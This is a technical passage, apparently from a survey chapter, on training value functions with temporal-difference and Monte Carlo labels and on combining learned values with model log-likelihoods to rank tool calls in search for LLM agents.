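The total loss is the value loss plus β times the change loss, with β = 1 in the experiments. The change loss compares the change in the score between two steps with the change in the target. Suppose the targets are 0.70 and 0.75. Scores of 0.80 and 0.85 are both 0.10 too high, but they rise by 0.05, as the targets do, so the change loss is zero. Scores of 0.80 and 0.65 have the same value loss but a change loss of 0.04.

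The change loss is useful for search because candidates from one history share the same previous step. A value function that correctly predicts each candidate's change from that step also ranks the candidates correctly, even if it misjudges how hard the task is. Xi and colleagues report that removing the change loss lowered results on the agent tasks in both best-of-N and beam search. The loss requires labels that differ from step to step. If the outcome of a run is copied to every step, the target for each change is zero, and the loss pushes the scores towards the same value at every step.

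### Two tests of AgentPRM

The researchers derive the change loss from the advantage, and the derivation requires deterministic transitions. If a call always has the same result, the value after the response equals the Q of the call, so the change in Q from one step to the next is the advantage of the new action. With random responses, the change has two parts:

Q(hₜ, aₜ) − Q(hₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁) = [ Q(hₜ, aₜ) − V(hₜ) ] + [ V(hₜ) − Q(hₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁) ]

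The first bracket is the merit of the new action. The second is luck, meaning how much better or worse the last tool response was than expected. Suppose the agent opens the refund policy, an action with a Q of 0.80, and gets the error page, which leaves a value of 0.35. It then tries again, which has a Q of 0.45. The merit of trying again is 0.45 − 0.35 = +0.10, but the change in Q is 0.45 − 0.80 = −0.35, because the error page added a luck term of 0.35 − 0.80 = −0.45.

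The damage is probably limited, because the search ranks by the function's score, which is still an estimate of Q, and the function can read the error page in the history. But the change no longer measures only progress, so a developer should not use it to measure progress when tools time out or return different results on different days. The experiments can't show how much this matters, because the researchers treat their three simulated environments as deterministic.

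The comparison with Monte Carlo labels needs more caution. For the Monte Carlo version, Xi and colleagues took one trajectory per task and restarted the agent 16 times from each step. The table gives their results with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. BabyAI is a grid world where the agent follows written instructions, and GSM8K is a set of school math problems. The beam search uses a width of eight, with eight candidates per step. Token counts are relative to the TD version on the same task.

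| Task | Labels | Tokens sampled for labels | Best of 64 runs | Beam search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | Monte Carlo | 1.9× | 72.0 | 70.5 |
| WebShop | TD | 1.0× | 74.0 | 76.0 |
| BabyAI | Monte Carlo | 2.8× | 93.1 | 88.3 |
| BabyAI | TD | 1.0× | 94.4 | 89.8 |
| GSM8K | Monte Carlo | 1.5× | 65.0 | 70.1 |
| GSM8K | TD | 1.0× | 74.7 | 73.4 |

TD labels outperformed Monte Carlo labels in every comparison and required fewer sampled tokens. However, the Monte Carlo version used the any-success label over 16 restarts, which hardly separates a fair action from a good one. Xi and colleagues did not test the average over the same restarts. The Monte Carlo version was also trained on the steps of one trajectory per task, while the TD version was trained on those of sixteen.

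A second baseline copies the final outcome to every step, which is closer to what most developers would otherwise do. On WebShop with a beam width of four, it scored 59.0 against AgentPRM's 72.5 with the 3-billion-parameter agent, but 50.0 against 51.5 with a smaller agent. AgentPRM was also trained with the change loss, so even the larger gap can't be attributed to the labels alone. AgentPRM's labels are also close to Monte Carlo ones here. WebShop runs had at most six rounds, so with λ = 0.95 the final reward has a weight of at least 0.95⁵, or 77%, in every target. The results support the method as a whole, and particularly its low sampling requirements, more than they support learning from estimates.

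### Varying lambda and the discount

Zainullina and colleagues ran a cleaner test on their software engineering agent, varying only λ. They trained value functions with squared error on λ-returns and used each to choose among four candidate actions per step. The success rate was highest at λ = 0.7, above the rates for both one-step targets and Monte Carlo labels. This is direct evidence that relying partly on value estimates of later states can improve a search. It comes from one agent and 50 test problems, so the best λ may well differ elsewhere.

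The result also depended on having plenty of data. As the researchers cut the training set in stages from 80,000 trajectories to 20,000, the guided agent's success rate tended to fall. They suspect that part of the drop came from the value estimates used in the training targets, which had too little time to settle. This is plausible for long runs, because with thirty steps to go, λ = 0.7 gives the final reward a weight of only about 0.00002. The outcome therefore has almost no direct effect on the value estimates for early steps, which can't become accurate until the later estimates do. The researchers did not retune the training for the smaller sets, and a higher λ might have worked better for them.

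Their discount experiment used Monte Carlo labels. As γ approached 1, the agent solved more problems and its runs grew longer. The researchers read the runs and found that a higher γ kept the agent from skipping vital steps, such as reproducing the reported bug or running tests. A discount discourages these steps because, as with the labels of Zhou and colleagues, it can rank a short attempt above a more reliable one. For a tool-calling agent that should check before it acts, γ = 1 is the safer starting point, and a developer who wants shorter runs can add an explicit step penalty to the score.

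### Critics trained alongside the policy

In reinforcement learning, a critic usually learns by temporal differences while the policy is also changing. Training uses the critic's advantages to determine which actions to make more likely, and updates both models on each new batch of runs. A developer who has trained an agent this way already has a value function and might use it for search.

For language agents, this approach is usually traced to ArCHer (2024). *VETTA* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes ArCHer as learning values for whole utterances and using them to guide a policy that writes token by token. The choice of utterances or tokens as the unit matters because λ shrinks a TD error once per unit. At λ = 0.95, an error loses 5% of its weight over one turn if the unit is a turn, but more than 99% over a 100-token action if the unit is a token.

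Critic outputs suggest that turns are the natural unit. In *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Ren, Yang and colleagues (2026) examined a token-level critic on 2,048 trajectories of a search agent. In the median trajectory, differences between turns accounted for 89.5% of the variance in the critic's values. This fits the agent loop, since new evidence arrives with tool responses. However, these are one critic's estimates, and the true values could vary more within a turn than those estimates do.

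VETTA estimates values for both turns and tokens, using one shared network with two output heads. The turn head estimates the value before the agent starts to write an action, and the token head does so before each token. Chen and colleagues set both γ and λ to 0.95 for turns and to 1 for tokens, so the turn head learns from TD targets while the token head in effect learns from Monte Carlo labels. On Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle with rewards only for success, the agent solved 35.4% of the puzzles with token-level training alone, 78.1% with turn-level training alone, and 84.9% with both. On ScienceWorld, a set of simulated science tasks, the figures were 40.6%, 50.7% and 52.2%.

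Training separate heads for the turn and token targets also raised success on WebShop, from 65.0% with a single head trained on both to 72.8%. One likely reason is that the discounted turn target and the undiscounted token target differ at the position where both apply. During search, the turn head provides V, which can be estimated only after the tool responds. Near the end of an action, the token head's output approximates Q.

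These experiments measured how well a critic trained a policy, which is a different task from ranking candidates in a search. VETTA's critic kept only the first two of the base model's 28 layers, and agents trained with it did better than those trained with the full-depth critic. But when Zainullina and colleagues used value functions for search, large models clearly outperformed small ones. A critic that works well in training may therefore be too coarse to choose among four similar tool calls.

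*Hista and Numca* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested token-level critics on a mathematical reasoning benchmark, comparing their estimates for about 5,000 unfinished solutions with values measured by running 20 continuations from each. On problems it had not trained on, the better critic was off by 0.161 on average, compared with 0.164 for a baseline that gave every point in a solution the average result of 40 attempts at the same problem. Some of this error is noise in the reference values, which with 20 continuations can reach about 0.09 on its own. Even so, the critic's estimates were nearly identical to the problem averages. Such a critic can separate hard problems from easy ones, but it is of little use for choosing a branch because it gives almost the same score to every candidate within a problem.

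In the same test, λ = 1 gave a smaller error than λ = 0.95 (0.161 against 0.169). This is consistent with the peak at 0.7 in the software engineering experiments, because those apply λ per step rather than per token. The outcome's influence fades within a few dozen words at 0.95 per token but extends over several complete tool calls at 0.7 per step.

Rewards that come only at the end can also make turn-level training unstable. In *VAGEN*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained agents that see images, computing advantages first across turns and then across the tokens in each turn. Used alone, this method brought large but inconsistent gains, and training could become unstable in environments without frequent, accurate intermediate rewards. Training was steadier when the researchers also rewarded the agent at every turn for describing the scene correctly and predicting what would happen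 next. Many tool-calling tasks have no such check on intermediate steps.

### Learning from lookahead without rewards

Self-Taught Lookahead takes the reliance on estimates to its limit by using no rewards at all. Mendes and Ritter (2025), in *Language Models can Self-Improve at State-Value Estimation for Better Search*, start with a general language model that reads a history and writes a short rationale and a value. During a tree search, they try several actions from each history and score the results. The training target is the best of these scores:

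y(h) = γ · max v(h′)

Here h′ ranges over the histories that the tried actions lead to. The value model then learns to write out the best action, the resulting page, the rationale for that page's score, and finally the target value. After training, it generates one step of lookahead as text before it outputs a number.

This can work because later histories are often easier to evaluate. A model may be unable to predict from a search page whether the agent will reach the right product, but it can check whether the product on the next page matches the request. Lookahead uses the value of the later history to estimate the value of the one before it.

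The researchers generated about 1,500 examples from 50 WebShop tasks and used them to train an 8-billion-parameter Llama value model. At each step, a GPT-3.5 agent then proposed several actions and took the one the value model scored highest. On 500 test tasks, this raised the success rate from 26.4% to 36.6%, counting a task as successful if at least one of three attempts worked. With the much larger GPT-4o as the value model, the rate was 40.6%. The agent never had to press the buy button during data collection, which is useful when the final action cannot be undone.

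Most of the gain came from adding the written rationale, and the TD target contributed little by itself. In a smaller comparison, success was 30% with the untrained value model, 34% after training on lookahead values alone, 32% when the text of the next action and page was added, and 42% when the rationale was added as well.

Without rewards, the value estimates are not tied to anything outside the model. If γ is 1, for example, a value function that gives 0.5 to every history matches its targets exactly. In practice, the estimates depend on the model's initial scores for pages near the end. If it scores a full refund as always correct, lookahead spreads that error to earlier steps, and no failed run corrects it. Taking the maximum also biases the estimates upward. If three pages all have a true value of 0.5 and their estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.1, the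 highest estimate averages about 0.58.

Repeating the process helps only on simple tasks. On WebShop, Mendes and Ritter found no benefit from a second round, which they attribute to the difficulty of predicting more than one step ahead on complex pages. On the Game of 24, an arithmetic puzzle, they ran four rounds, and results on unseen puzzles fell before recovering. Self-Taught Lookahead is a reasonable way to start when outcomes are hard to check. Where a developer can check outcomes, even a few hundred would give the value function the real results its training lacks.

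### Moving targets and old data

TD training can become unstable because the value function produces both the estimate and the target used to train it. If gradient descent could change both, it could reduce the error by moving the later estimate towards the earlier one, when training should do the reverse. Implementations therefore treat the target as a constant during each update.

AgentPRM and VETTA differ in how often they recompute their targets. AgentPRM does so for every batch, which spreads both improvements and mistakes quickly. If one update raises the scores of all histories that contain an error page, the next targets already include the increase. VETTA computes its targets before each round of updates and keeps them fixed until the round ends. This is steadier, but by the end of the round the targets are stale because the value function has changed. Staleness is especially harmful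 when λ = 0, since the final reward moves back only one step per refresh along any single run. A twenty-step run then needs about twenty refreshes before its outcome affects the value estimate at the start.

Training is most likely to go wrong at the start, when a new output layer produces arbitrary numbers and one-step targets train the function to match them. Some methods for training reasoning models therefore train the critic on its own before using it to train the policy. A simple alternative for a search project is to start with λ = 1, where the targets contain no estimates, and lower λ later.

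The usual targets follow the actions in stored trajectories, so they estimate values for the policy that produced the data rather than the new one. With one-step targets, a developer can instead give the stored history hₜ₊₁ to the new policy, let it propose an action a′, and use q(hₜ₊₁, a′) as the target, without calling a tool. Monte Carlo labels cannot be updated this way because the outcome comes from the old policy's run. But the one-step method depends on accurate estimates for actions that may never appear in the data. If the new policy calls a fee calculator that the old one never used, q for that call is a guess, and training passes any error in that guess to earlier steps.

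Taking the maximum over many proposed actions makes overestimation worse, because it favors the actions whose values are most overestimated. The same thing happens when a developer trains on runs in which a search picked actions by value. Real outcomes correct the inflated values, but only slowly when λ is low, so training on guided runs is a good reason to raise λ.

### Systems that use Monte Carlo labels instead

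Several recent systems train their value functions on the final outcome instead of by temporal differences. *KARL* copies the outcome to every token the policy wrote, and Zhou and colleagues discount it by the number of steps remaining. Ren and colleagues use λ = 0.80 across turns to compute advantages for the policy, but train the critic with λ = 1, directly on the final reward. Xi and colleagues list six earlier agent systems for comparison and classify five of them as Monte Carlo methods.

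Monte Carlo labels are a sensible default. They are calculated once per run, never need updating, and do not depend on how the value function is initialized. Their noise averages out when runs are easy to collect, and in short runs a λ-return with a high λ gives nearly the same label. TD labels are most useful when runs are long and hard to collect, and many pass through similar situations, so that the outcomes of some runs can inform the labels for others.

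A developer can choose between Monte Carlo and temporal-difference labels by experiment. The same code produces both, with λ = 1 giving Monte Carlo labels, and the same stored trajectories work for every value of λ. Trying λ at 1, 0.9 and 0.7 per step requires training the value function three times, but no further tool calls until the search is tested on held-out tasks.

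## Combining the value with the model's log-likelihood

When the value function and the policy's log-likelihood rank candidates differently, as they do on order 4417, a search can rank by the value alone or by a combination of the two. Combining them requires a weight to put them on a comparable scale, because the value is a chance of success and the log-likelihood is a logarithm.

### The additive score

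The usual derivation looks for a new policy that earns more reward than the old one without straying far from it. Write π′(a | h) for the new policy's probabilities. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far it strays:

D(π′, π) = Σ π′(a | h) · ln [ π′(a | h) / π(a | h) ]

The divergence is zero when the two policies agree, and it grows when the new policy often takes actions that the old one rarely takes. The new policy should maximise

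J = Σ π′(a | h) · Q(h, a) − β · D(π′, π)

where β is a positive number that sets the price of divergence. To find the maximum, define a particular policy

π⁺(a | h) = π(a | h) · exp(Q(h, a) / β) / Z

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives Q = β ln(π⁺ / π) + β ln Z, and substituting this into J leaves

J = β ln Z − β · D(π′, π⁺)

The first term is the same for every choice of π′, and a divergence is never negative, so J is highest when π′ equals π⁺. The best new policy is therefore the old one multiplied by exp(Q/β) and rescaled. Since Z is the same for every action, the logarithm of this policy ranks actions by

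additive score = ln π(a | h) + Q(h, a) / β

A small β makes the value dominate, and a large β makes the log-likelihood dominate.

Suppose a weaker policy now handles order 4417, so the figures differ from those in the earlier examples. The last column is the logarithm of the product score, explained below.

| Action | Log-likelihood | Value | Additive, β = 0.2 | Additive, β = 0.5 | Log of product |
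|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: issue the refund now | −0.5 | 0.35 | 1.25 | 0.20 | −1.55 |
| B: read the refund policy | −1.6 | 0.70 | 1.90 | −0.20 | −1.96 |
| C: search again by name | −2.3 | 0.40 | −0.30 | −1.50 | −3.22 |

B has the highest value. Under the additive score, B still ranks first at β = 0.2, but A ranks first at β = 0.5. B's value is 0.35 higher than A's and its log-likelihood is 1.1 lower, so the choice switches at β = 0.35 / 1.1, or about 0.32. C cannot rank first at any β because B has both a higher value and a higher log-likelihood.

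If the values were exact and only success mattered, β should be as close to zero as possible, because there would be no reason to stay near the old policy when the value function correctly gives B a higher value. A larger β can help when the value function is learned, because it was trained on few examples of actions that the policy rarely takes, and its estimates for them are less reliable. A low log-likelihood is a rough sign that an action is one of these.

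The derivation also gives probabilities to sample from, whereas beam search keeps the highest-scoring candidates. At β = 0.2, and ignoring actions outside the table, the new policy would choose B 61% of the time and A 32%. A search with beam width one would choose B every time, which departs further from the old policy than the new policy does.

### Shifting the probability of each token

Snell, Kostrikov and colleagues (2022), in *Offline RL for Natural Language Generation with Implicit Language Q Learning*, apply the same formula one token at a time. Their value function learns from stored conversations and outputs a Q for every possible next token. At run time, they adjust the language model's probabilities:

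π′(token | h) ∝ π(token | h) · exp[ β · (Q − V) ]

Subtracting V changes nothing, because V is the same for every candidate token. Their β multiplies the advantage and is the reciprocal of the β in the additive score, so 5 in their formula corresponds to 0.2 here. Because the adjustment applies while the model is writing, it can steer the model away from a wrong amount in the middle of a refund call, whereas a step-level search can only choose among finished calls.

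The researchers tested the method on an agent that asks questions about a hidden picture. The agent lost one point for each turn in which its questions didn't identify the picture, and two points for each yes-or-no answer it received. It scored −5.57 on average when the researchers used a value function to adjust its probabilities. When they used the same value function to train a new policy instead, the score was −5.96 and varied about six times as much across training settings.

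They also tried generating text from the value function without the language model's probabilities. This worked only when they carefully tuned a training penalty that lowers Q for unusual tokens. Adding the language model back made the method much less sensitive to that penalty. This result supports combining the two scores, but mainly when scoring individual tokens, because the value function then has to score tens of thousands of tokens, most of them implausible at any given point. A step-level search scores only a few calls that the policy has already proposed, so it has less need for the language model's likelihood as a second check on plausibility.

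### The product score

SayCan, a system for a kitchen robot, multiplies the two numbers. Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022), in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, gave the robot a fixed list of skills, such as "find a sponge". A language model estimates how likely each skill is to be the right next step for the user's instruction. A value function, trained by temporal differences, estimates the chance that the robot can complete the skill from its current position. The robot executes the skill with the highest product. In logarithms,

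log of product score = ln π(a | h) + ln V

where V is the estimated chance of success. The researchers assume that a skill that fails makes no progress, and that a skill that succeeds makes progress with the probability given by the language model. The product is then proportional to the chance that the skill both works and helps.

That argument depends on SayCan's value function predicting whether one skill will work, not whether the whole task will succeed. Ranking skills by this value alone would make the robot choose the easiest one, even if it were irrelevant to the request, so the language model has to score relevance.

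A Q-value for the whole task already accounts for relevance, because an irrelevant call does not lead to success. Multiplying this Q-value by π(a | h) gives the probability that the policy takes the action and then succeeds. By Bayes' rule, dividing this product by the state value gives the share of successful runs that begin with the action. For order 4417, the products are 0.21 for A, 0.14 for B and 0.04 for C. A has the highest product because the policy chooses it so often that most successful runs begin with it. Ranking actions by this product works well for imitating successful runs, but it is a poor way to find the action most likely to lead to success.

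The product score also depends on the ratio between values rather than their difference. Doubling the value adds ln 2, or 0.69, whether the value rises from 0.35 to 0.70 or from 0.01 to 0.02. With the additive score at β = 0.2, the first change adds 1.75 and the second only 0.05. Between A and B, the product score behaves like an additive score with β at about 0.50. With the product score, a value of zero rules out an action, which makes sense for a door that the robot cannot open but is harsh when the value is an uncertain estimate.

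There is a second way to arrive at the product. The additive score assumes that only the current step departs from the old policy. If every later step may depart too, at the same price, and the tools are deterministic, an action with success probability Q has the weight

1 − Q + Q · exp(1/β)

in place of exp(Q/β). At β = 0.2, exp(1/β) is about 148, so the weight is almost proportional to Q and the ranking is nearly that of the product score. With this weight, A beats B at every β, since B's weight is less than twice A's and the policy is three times as likely to choose A. The reasoning is that an agent able to steer all its later steps can rescue many runs that begin with A. A refund is a bad place to rely on this, because no later step may be able to recover money that the shop has paid out.

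### Results with the product score

On 101 instructions, SayCan chose a correct sequence of skills 84% of the time, compared with 67% when it used the language model's score alone. The gap was widest, 64% against 18%, on 11 instructions for which the right plan depended on the robot's current situation. Ahn and colleagues did not test the same value function without the language model's probabilities, which would have made little sense for this kind of value.

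Liu, Logeswaran and colleagues (2023), in *A Picture is Worth a Thousand Words*, applied the SayCan score to simulated household tasks, with a language model proposing the actions. They illustrate a weakness of the score with a driver who meets a "road closed" sign. Turning around and driving on are both feasible, and a language model that does not receive the image has no reason to prefer turning around. A value for the whole task could distinguish the two. In their experiments, a small language model that ignored the images completed 35.4% of familiar tasks on one benchmark. The SayCan score raised this to 51.2% with perfect knowledge of which actions were feasible, but only to 36.6% with a learned estimate of feasibility.

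In *SayCanPay*, Hazra, Zuidberg Dos Martires and De Raedt (2023) add a third factor that comes closer to Q. "Say" is the language model's probability, "Can" is the feasibility of the action, and "Pay" estimates its long-term payoff. They train Pay on expert plans, with a discounted reward for each expert action and zero for actions from other plans. A beam search of width three then ranks sequences by the logarithm of the product of the three factors. The table shows results for a 13-billion-parameter Vicuna model, out of 100 plans in each test.

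| Task and measure | Say | Say × Can | Say × Can × Pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| BabyAI, plan succeeds | 72 | 94 | 94 |
| BabyAI, plan succeeds and is as short as the expert's | 56 | 56 | 62 |
| VirtualHome, plan succeeds | 48 | 52 | 53 |
| VirtualHome, plan succeeds and is as short as the expert's | 20 | 26 | 30 |

Most of the gain in success comes from feasibility, while the payoff estimate mainly shortens the plans. This fits how Pay learns, since its discount rewards actions close to the end of an expert plan.

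The learned factors sometimes greatly reduced success on unfamiliar tasks. When a Flan-T5 model had to place blocks in bowls with new colours or more blocks, beam search succeeded on 96 of 100 tasks with Say alone, 22 with Say and Can, and 24 with all three. Including the log-likelihood did not protect the search from bad estimates. This is likely in part because the logarithm of an estimate close to zero is a large negative number, which can outweigh almost any difference in likelihood.

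### Scoring a partial trajectory

A beam search also has to compare trajectories several steps long. Log-likelihoods add up over the steps, but the value term appears only once:

score = Σ ln π(aᵢ | hᵢ) + Q(hₜ, aₜ) / β

The sum runs from the first step to step t, and the value is the estimate for the latest action. If the search has already executed that action, V for the resulting history replaces Q.

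The score includes only the latest value estimate because every estimate along a trajectory predicts the same final reward. Suppose one trajectory has estimates of 0.6, 0.7 and then 0.5, because the last tool response revealed a problem, and another has 0.3, 0.4 and then 0.8. The second now has the higher predicted reward, but adding up the estimates gives 1.8 for the first and 1.5 for the second. Adding up estimates also favours longer trajectories, since each extra step adds a number that is zero or more.

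Unlike a value, an advantage measures the change made by a single action. With deterministic tools, the advantages along a trajectory sum to the latest value minus the first, so within one task they give the same ranking as the latest value. When tool responses are random, the sum excludes the effect of chance in those responses. A trajectory with good actions keeps its high score even if a tool broke and its prospects are now poor, so the latest value is the better guide.

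A score for the correctness of each step can also accumulate. Xie, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Evaluation Guided Beam Search for Reasoning*, ask the language model whether its newest step is correct, as a multiple-choice question, and use the probability of the answer "correct" as a confidence C. A partial solution has the score

Π π(sᵢ | hᵢ)^λ · C(sᵢ)^(1 − λ)

where sᵢ is a reasoning step and λ, between 0 and 1, sets the weight of the likelihood. Multiplying the confidences is reasonable because each is about a different step, and a solution needs all its steps to be right. On GSM8K, the method raised the accuracy of a single solution from 72.0% to 80.2%, although it used 27,700 tokens per problem instead of 300. Replacing C with a value for the whole task, while keeping the product over steps, would count the same prospect repeatedly.

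In SayCanPay, Hazra and colleagues derive a score that uses the payoff estimate only once. Their beam search, however, carries the combined score from each step into the next, so the payoff estimates from earlier steps stay in the total. They also divide the score by the length of the plan. Anyone copying this design should keep the running log-likelihood separate, without dividing it, and recalculate the ranking score at each step.

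On long tasks, even the correct formula can give the log-likelihood too much weight. At β = 0.2, the value term lies between 0 and 5 however long the trajectory is, but differences in total log-likelihood keep growing, and after twenty steps they may determine nearly every comparison. Low probabilities on the policy's earlier actions are also little help in predicting the rest of the trajectory once the tool responses are in the history and available to the value function. A search can limit the effect by using only the log-likelihood of the latest step, or by averaging over steps.

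### Accumulated and future cost in ToolChain*

*ToolChain* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) searches over API calls by adapting A* search, a classic method for finding low-cost paths. It repeatedly expands the partial plan with the lowest sum of the cost so far and an estimate of the cost still to come. This has the same form as the score for a partial trajectory, with a sum over past steps and a single estimate for the future, except that in *ToolChain* lower is better.

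Neither cost uses log-probabilities or a trained value function. The cost of each past step is

(1 − m)^α · (1 − f)^(1 − α)

where m measures how closely the plan matches successful plans in memory, f is the share of sampled calls that were identical to this one, and α sets their relative weight. For the future cost, the language model imagines the rest of the plan, and the system works out how much of the imagined plan is already complete. It combines this with the typical position of the call in successful plans.

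Under these formulas, a step has zero cost if every sample is the same call, because f is then 1, even when there is evidence in memory that the call is wrong. Because the accumulated cost can rise by up to 1 per step while the future cost never exceeds 1, the search may also favour short plans that have barely begun over long ones that are nearly finished.

On ToolBench, a set of tool-use tasks, the system averaged 68.5% success with GPT-3.5-turbo, compared with 64.8% for Monte Carlo tree search and 59.3% for ReAct. With GPT-4, the figures were 74.7%, 72.1% and 69.6%. These experiments compare complete search methods, so they do not show how much the accumulated cost contributes.

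### Practical problems with log-likelihood

The policy's probabilities influence a search before any scoring, because they determine which calls become candidates. With six samples from the policy in the refund example, action A is missing less than 1% of the time, B 26% and C 53%. If a search draws many samples, keeps the duplicates, and picks one with probability proportional to exp(Q/β), it will choose each action in proportion to π(a | h) · exp(Q/β), which is the new policy from the derivation. Adding the log-likelihood to the score would square the policy's probabilities. The ratio of A's policy term to B's would grow from 3:1 to 9:1, and the switch from B to A would come at β = 0.16 instead of 0.32.

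Double counting of the likelihood is less clear in a beam search that merges duplicates and keeps the top scores, because merging discards how often each action was sampled. Unlikely actions are still at a disadvantage twice, since they are less likely to be sampled and their low likelihood then reduces their score. SayCan avoids this because it scores every skill on a fixed list. If a developer applies its formula to sampled tool calls, the likelihood affects both which calls are considered and how they are ranked.

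The log-likelihood term also penalizes longer calls. If each token has an average log-probability of −0.05, a 12-token call scores −0.6 and a 40-token call scores −2.0. At β = 0.2, the longer call needs an extra 0.28 in value to make up the difference. Dividing by the number of tokens removes this penalty, but it also shrinks the log-likelihood term, so β must be retuned. Averaging can also hide important errors. If the refund amount is a single token with a probability of 5%, it changes the average over 40 tokens by less than 0.1.

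Gurjar, Ishmam and Marino (2026), in *DORA Explorer*, score a candidate by the average log-probability of its tokens, minus a penalty for the variance of those log-probabilities. They observed that high-variance actions were often malformed or incoherent. Their method has no value function and uses the score to vary an agent's exploration in text games, but the same statistics could screen tool calls before a value function ranks them.

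The log-likelihood of the reasoning text can outweigh the rest of the score. At an average of −0.3 per token, 150 tokens of reasoning score −45 and 200 tokens score −60. This gap of 15 is three times the largest possible difference in the value term at β = 0.2, so the search would in effect pick the candidate with the shortest reasoning. Scoring only the call does not solve the problem. Once the model has written "I will issue the refund now", the refund call is almost certain, and its log-likelihood reflects only that the call matches the reasoning. The relevant quantity is the probability of the call averaged over all the reasoning that might precede it, and a simple estimate is the share of samples that end in the same call.

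A model may write the same query with its arguments in a different order, or ask for "refund" instead of "refunds", which splits the action's probability among equivalent calls. If action B has two equally likely forms, each has a log-likelihood of −2.3 instead of −1.6. At β = 0.2, B then scores 1.21 and ranks below A, which scores 1.25, only because B can be written in two ways. The harness should put calls into a standard form, merge those that match and add their probabilities. Zhuang and colleagues merge identical API calls, and for actions in ordinary language they use a second model to detect equivalent meanings. Gurjar and colleagues ask the model for a list of different actions in one response, because repeated sampling tends to return the same action. This gives more variety, but the frequencies in the list no longer estimate the policy's probabilities.

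Some commercial APIs do not return log-probabilities, or return them only for a few top tokens. A developer can instead estimate a call's probability from how often it appears among samples, but this estimate is coarse. With eight samples, the estimate for a call with a true probability of 0.20 has a standard error of 0.14. The frequencies also depend on the sampling temperature, which controls how varied the output is, so a developer should keep the temperature fixed when choosing β.

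### Scores from two versions of a model

The formula for the new policy can also run backwards. If training has already produced the best policy under a KL penalty, comparing it with the original model reveals the advantage that the training must have used:

Q(h, a) − V(h) = β · ln [ π_trained(a | h) / π_reference(a | h) ]

The reference is the model from which training started. Q and V in this equation include the penalty on future steps, so they are not plain success probabilities. With that caveat, a developer can score each action without training a value function. Zhai and colleagues compute a score of this form from the versions of their model before and after preference training.

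In *From r to Q*, Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) prove the relation for models trained by direct preference optimisation, treating each token as an action. They define Q to include the reference model's log-probability, which makes the trained model's log-likelihood equal to the advantage divided by β. Searching for likely text under such a model is therefore the same as value-guided search. In their experiments, a simple beam search did meaningfully better than ordinary sampling from the trained model. The result concerns text generation, where the current text and the chosen token fully determine the next text.

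Tool responses are less predictable, but *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* proves that the log-ratio still equals the advantage when they are random, and calls it the "progress advantage". But adding the log-ratios over a trajectory no longer recovers the total reward, because the sum omits gains and losses due to chance in the tool responses. The score is therefore better suited to judging actions than to comparing how well two branches are likely to do from their current states.

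The log-ratio avoids some of the faults of plain log-likelihood. In one customer-service run, the agent correctly refused to cancel a flight. Its correct tool calls had low log-probabilities under the trained model, probably because tool-call text is rarer than ordinary language. Both models assign such text a low probability, so the ratio cancels much of the effect, and these calls had a positive progress advantage.

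*Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* tests the score by using it to choose one of eight complete trajectories. The table gives average success over four benchmarks: BFCL for multi-turn tool calls, WebShop, AgentDojo for general tool use, and the airline tasks of τ²-bench.

| Method | Gemma 4 4B | Qwen3.5 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the eight trajectories | 33.1 | 54.7 |
| Single run with the most likely tokens | 33.4 | 54.6 |
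| Best trained reward model | 33.6 | 54.9 |
| Progress advantage | 38.8 | 62.1 |
| Perfect choice among the eight | 45.4 | 67.5 |

The gains came from WebShop and the airline tasks. On BFCL the score only matched the single run, and on AgentDojo it did slightly worse. For each task, the researchers chose how to combine token scores. This makes the figures somewhat optimistic, although they report that one fixed rule still beat the other methods. They used the score to select among finished trajectories, so the experiments do not show how well it would guide a beam search.

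The score depends heavily on the reference model. In a controlled test on Sokoban, the researchers knew the true reference because they had trained the model themselves. With that reference, choosing one of 128 runs by score gave a successful run on all 64 puzzles. With the related base model as the reference, it beat a random choice by only 4.1 percentage points. Developers using a public model often have only the base version to use as a reference, since few companies release intermediate checkpoints. They also need the weights or full log-probabilities of both models. The score reflects whatever the original training rewarded, so if that did not include checking a shop's fee rules, the ratio may not favour action B.

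### Tuning beta

The best β depends on the scale of both terms, so it varies between systems. Discounting the value, averaging the log-likelihood or training the policy further all change the balance between them. A reasonable starting point for β is the typical spread of the values among candidates from one history, divided by the spread of their log-likelihoods. For the three refund candidates, the standard deviations are 0.15 and 0.74, which gives a β of about 0.2.

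Where the environment is restorable, a developer can test many settings cheaply:

1. Save a sample of histories from held-out tasks and draw the usual number of candidates from each.
2. Record each candidate's value and log-likelihood, then run the policy from it to the end several times and record the success rate.
3. For each β, find the candidate that the score would choose in each history, and average the recorded success rates.

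The third step makes no tool calls, so it can cover a wide range of settings, such as 0.05, 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 1. It should also include the two extremes, value alone and log-likelihood alone. This test measures a single choice followed by the ordinary policy, so the developer should then run the full search with the two or three best settings. Without a restorable environment, only full runs are possible, and the range has to be narrower.

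With 200 tasks and a success rate near 50%, the standard error is about 3.5 percentage points, so small differences between settings are weak evidence that one is better. Running every setting on the same tasks reduces the noise in the comparison. The best setting needs a final test on tasks not used to choose it, because the highest of several noisy results tends to overstate the true success rate.

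### Value alone or a combined score

Hariri and colleagues describe beam search with an interchangeable score, where a learned value can "replace or augment" the likelihood. Many agent systems replace the likelihood. The beam search in *AgentRM* (2025) keeps the states that its reward model scores highest and uses no log-likelihood. KARL and the agents of Zainullina and colleagues also pick candidates by the value function alone.

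There appears to be no controlled comparison of value alone with a combined score for tool-calling agents. Such a test would keep the policy, value function, candidates and computing budget the same and change only β. The SayCan and SayCanPay studies combine learned scores with the likelihood but never test those scores without it. Snell and colleagues come closer, with a baseline that samples whole utterances and ranks them by Q alone. When well tuned, it performed about as well as shifting the token probabilities, but it was more sensitive to its settings and less than half as fast. The two methods also train their value functions differently, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the scoring rule.

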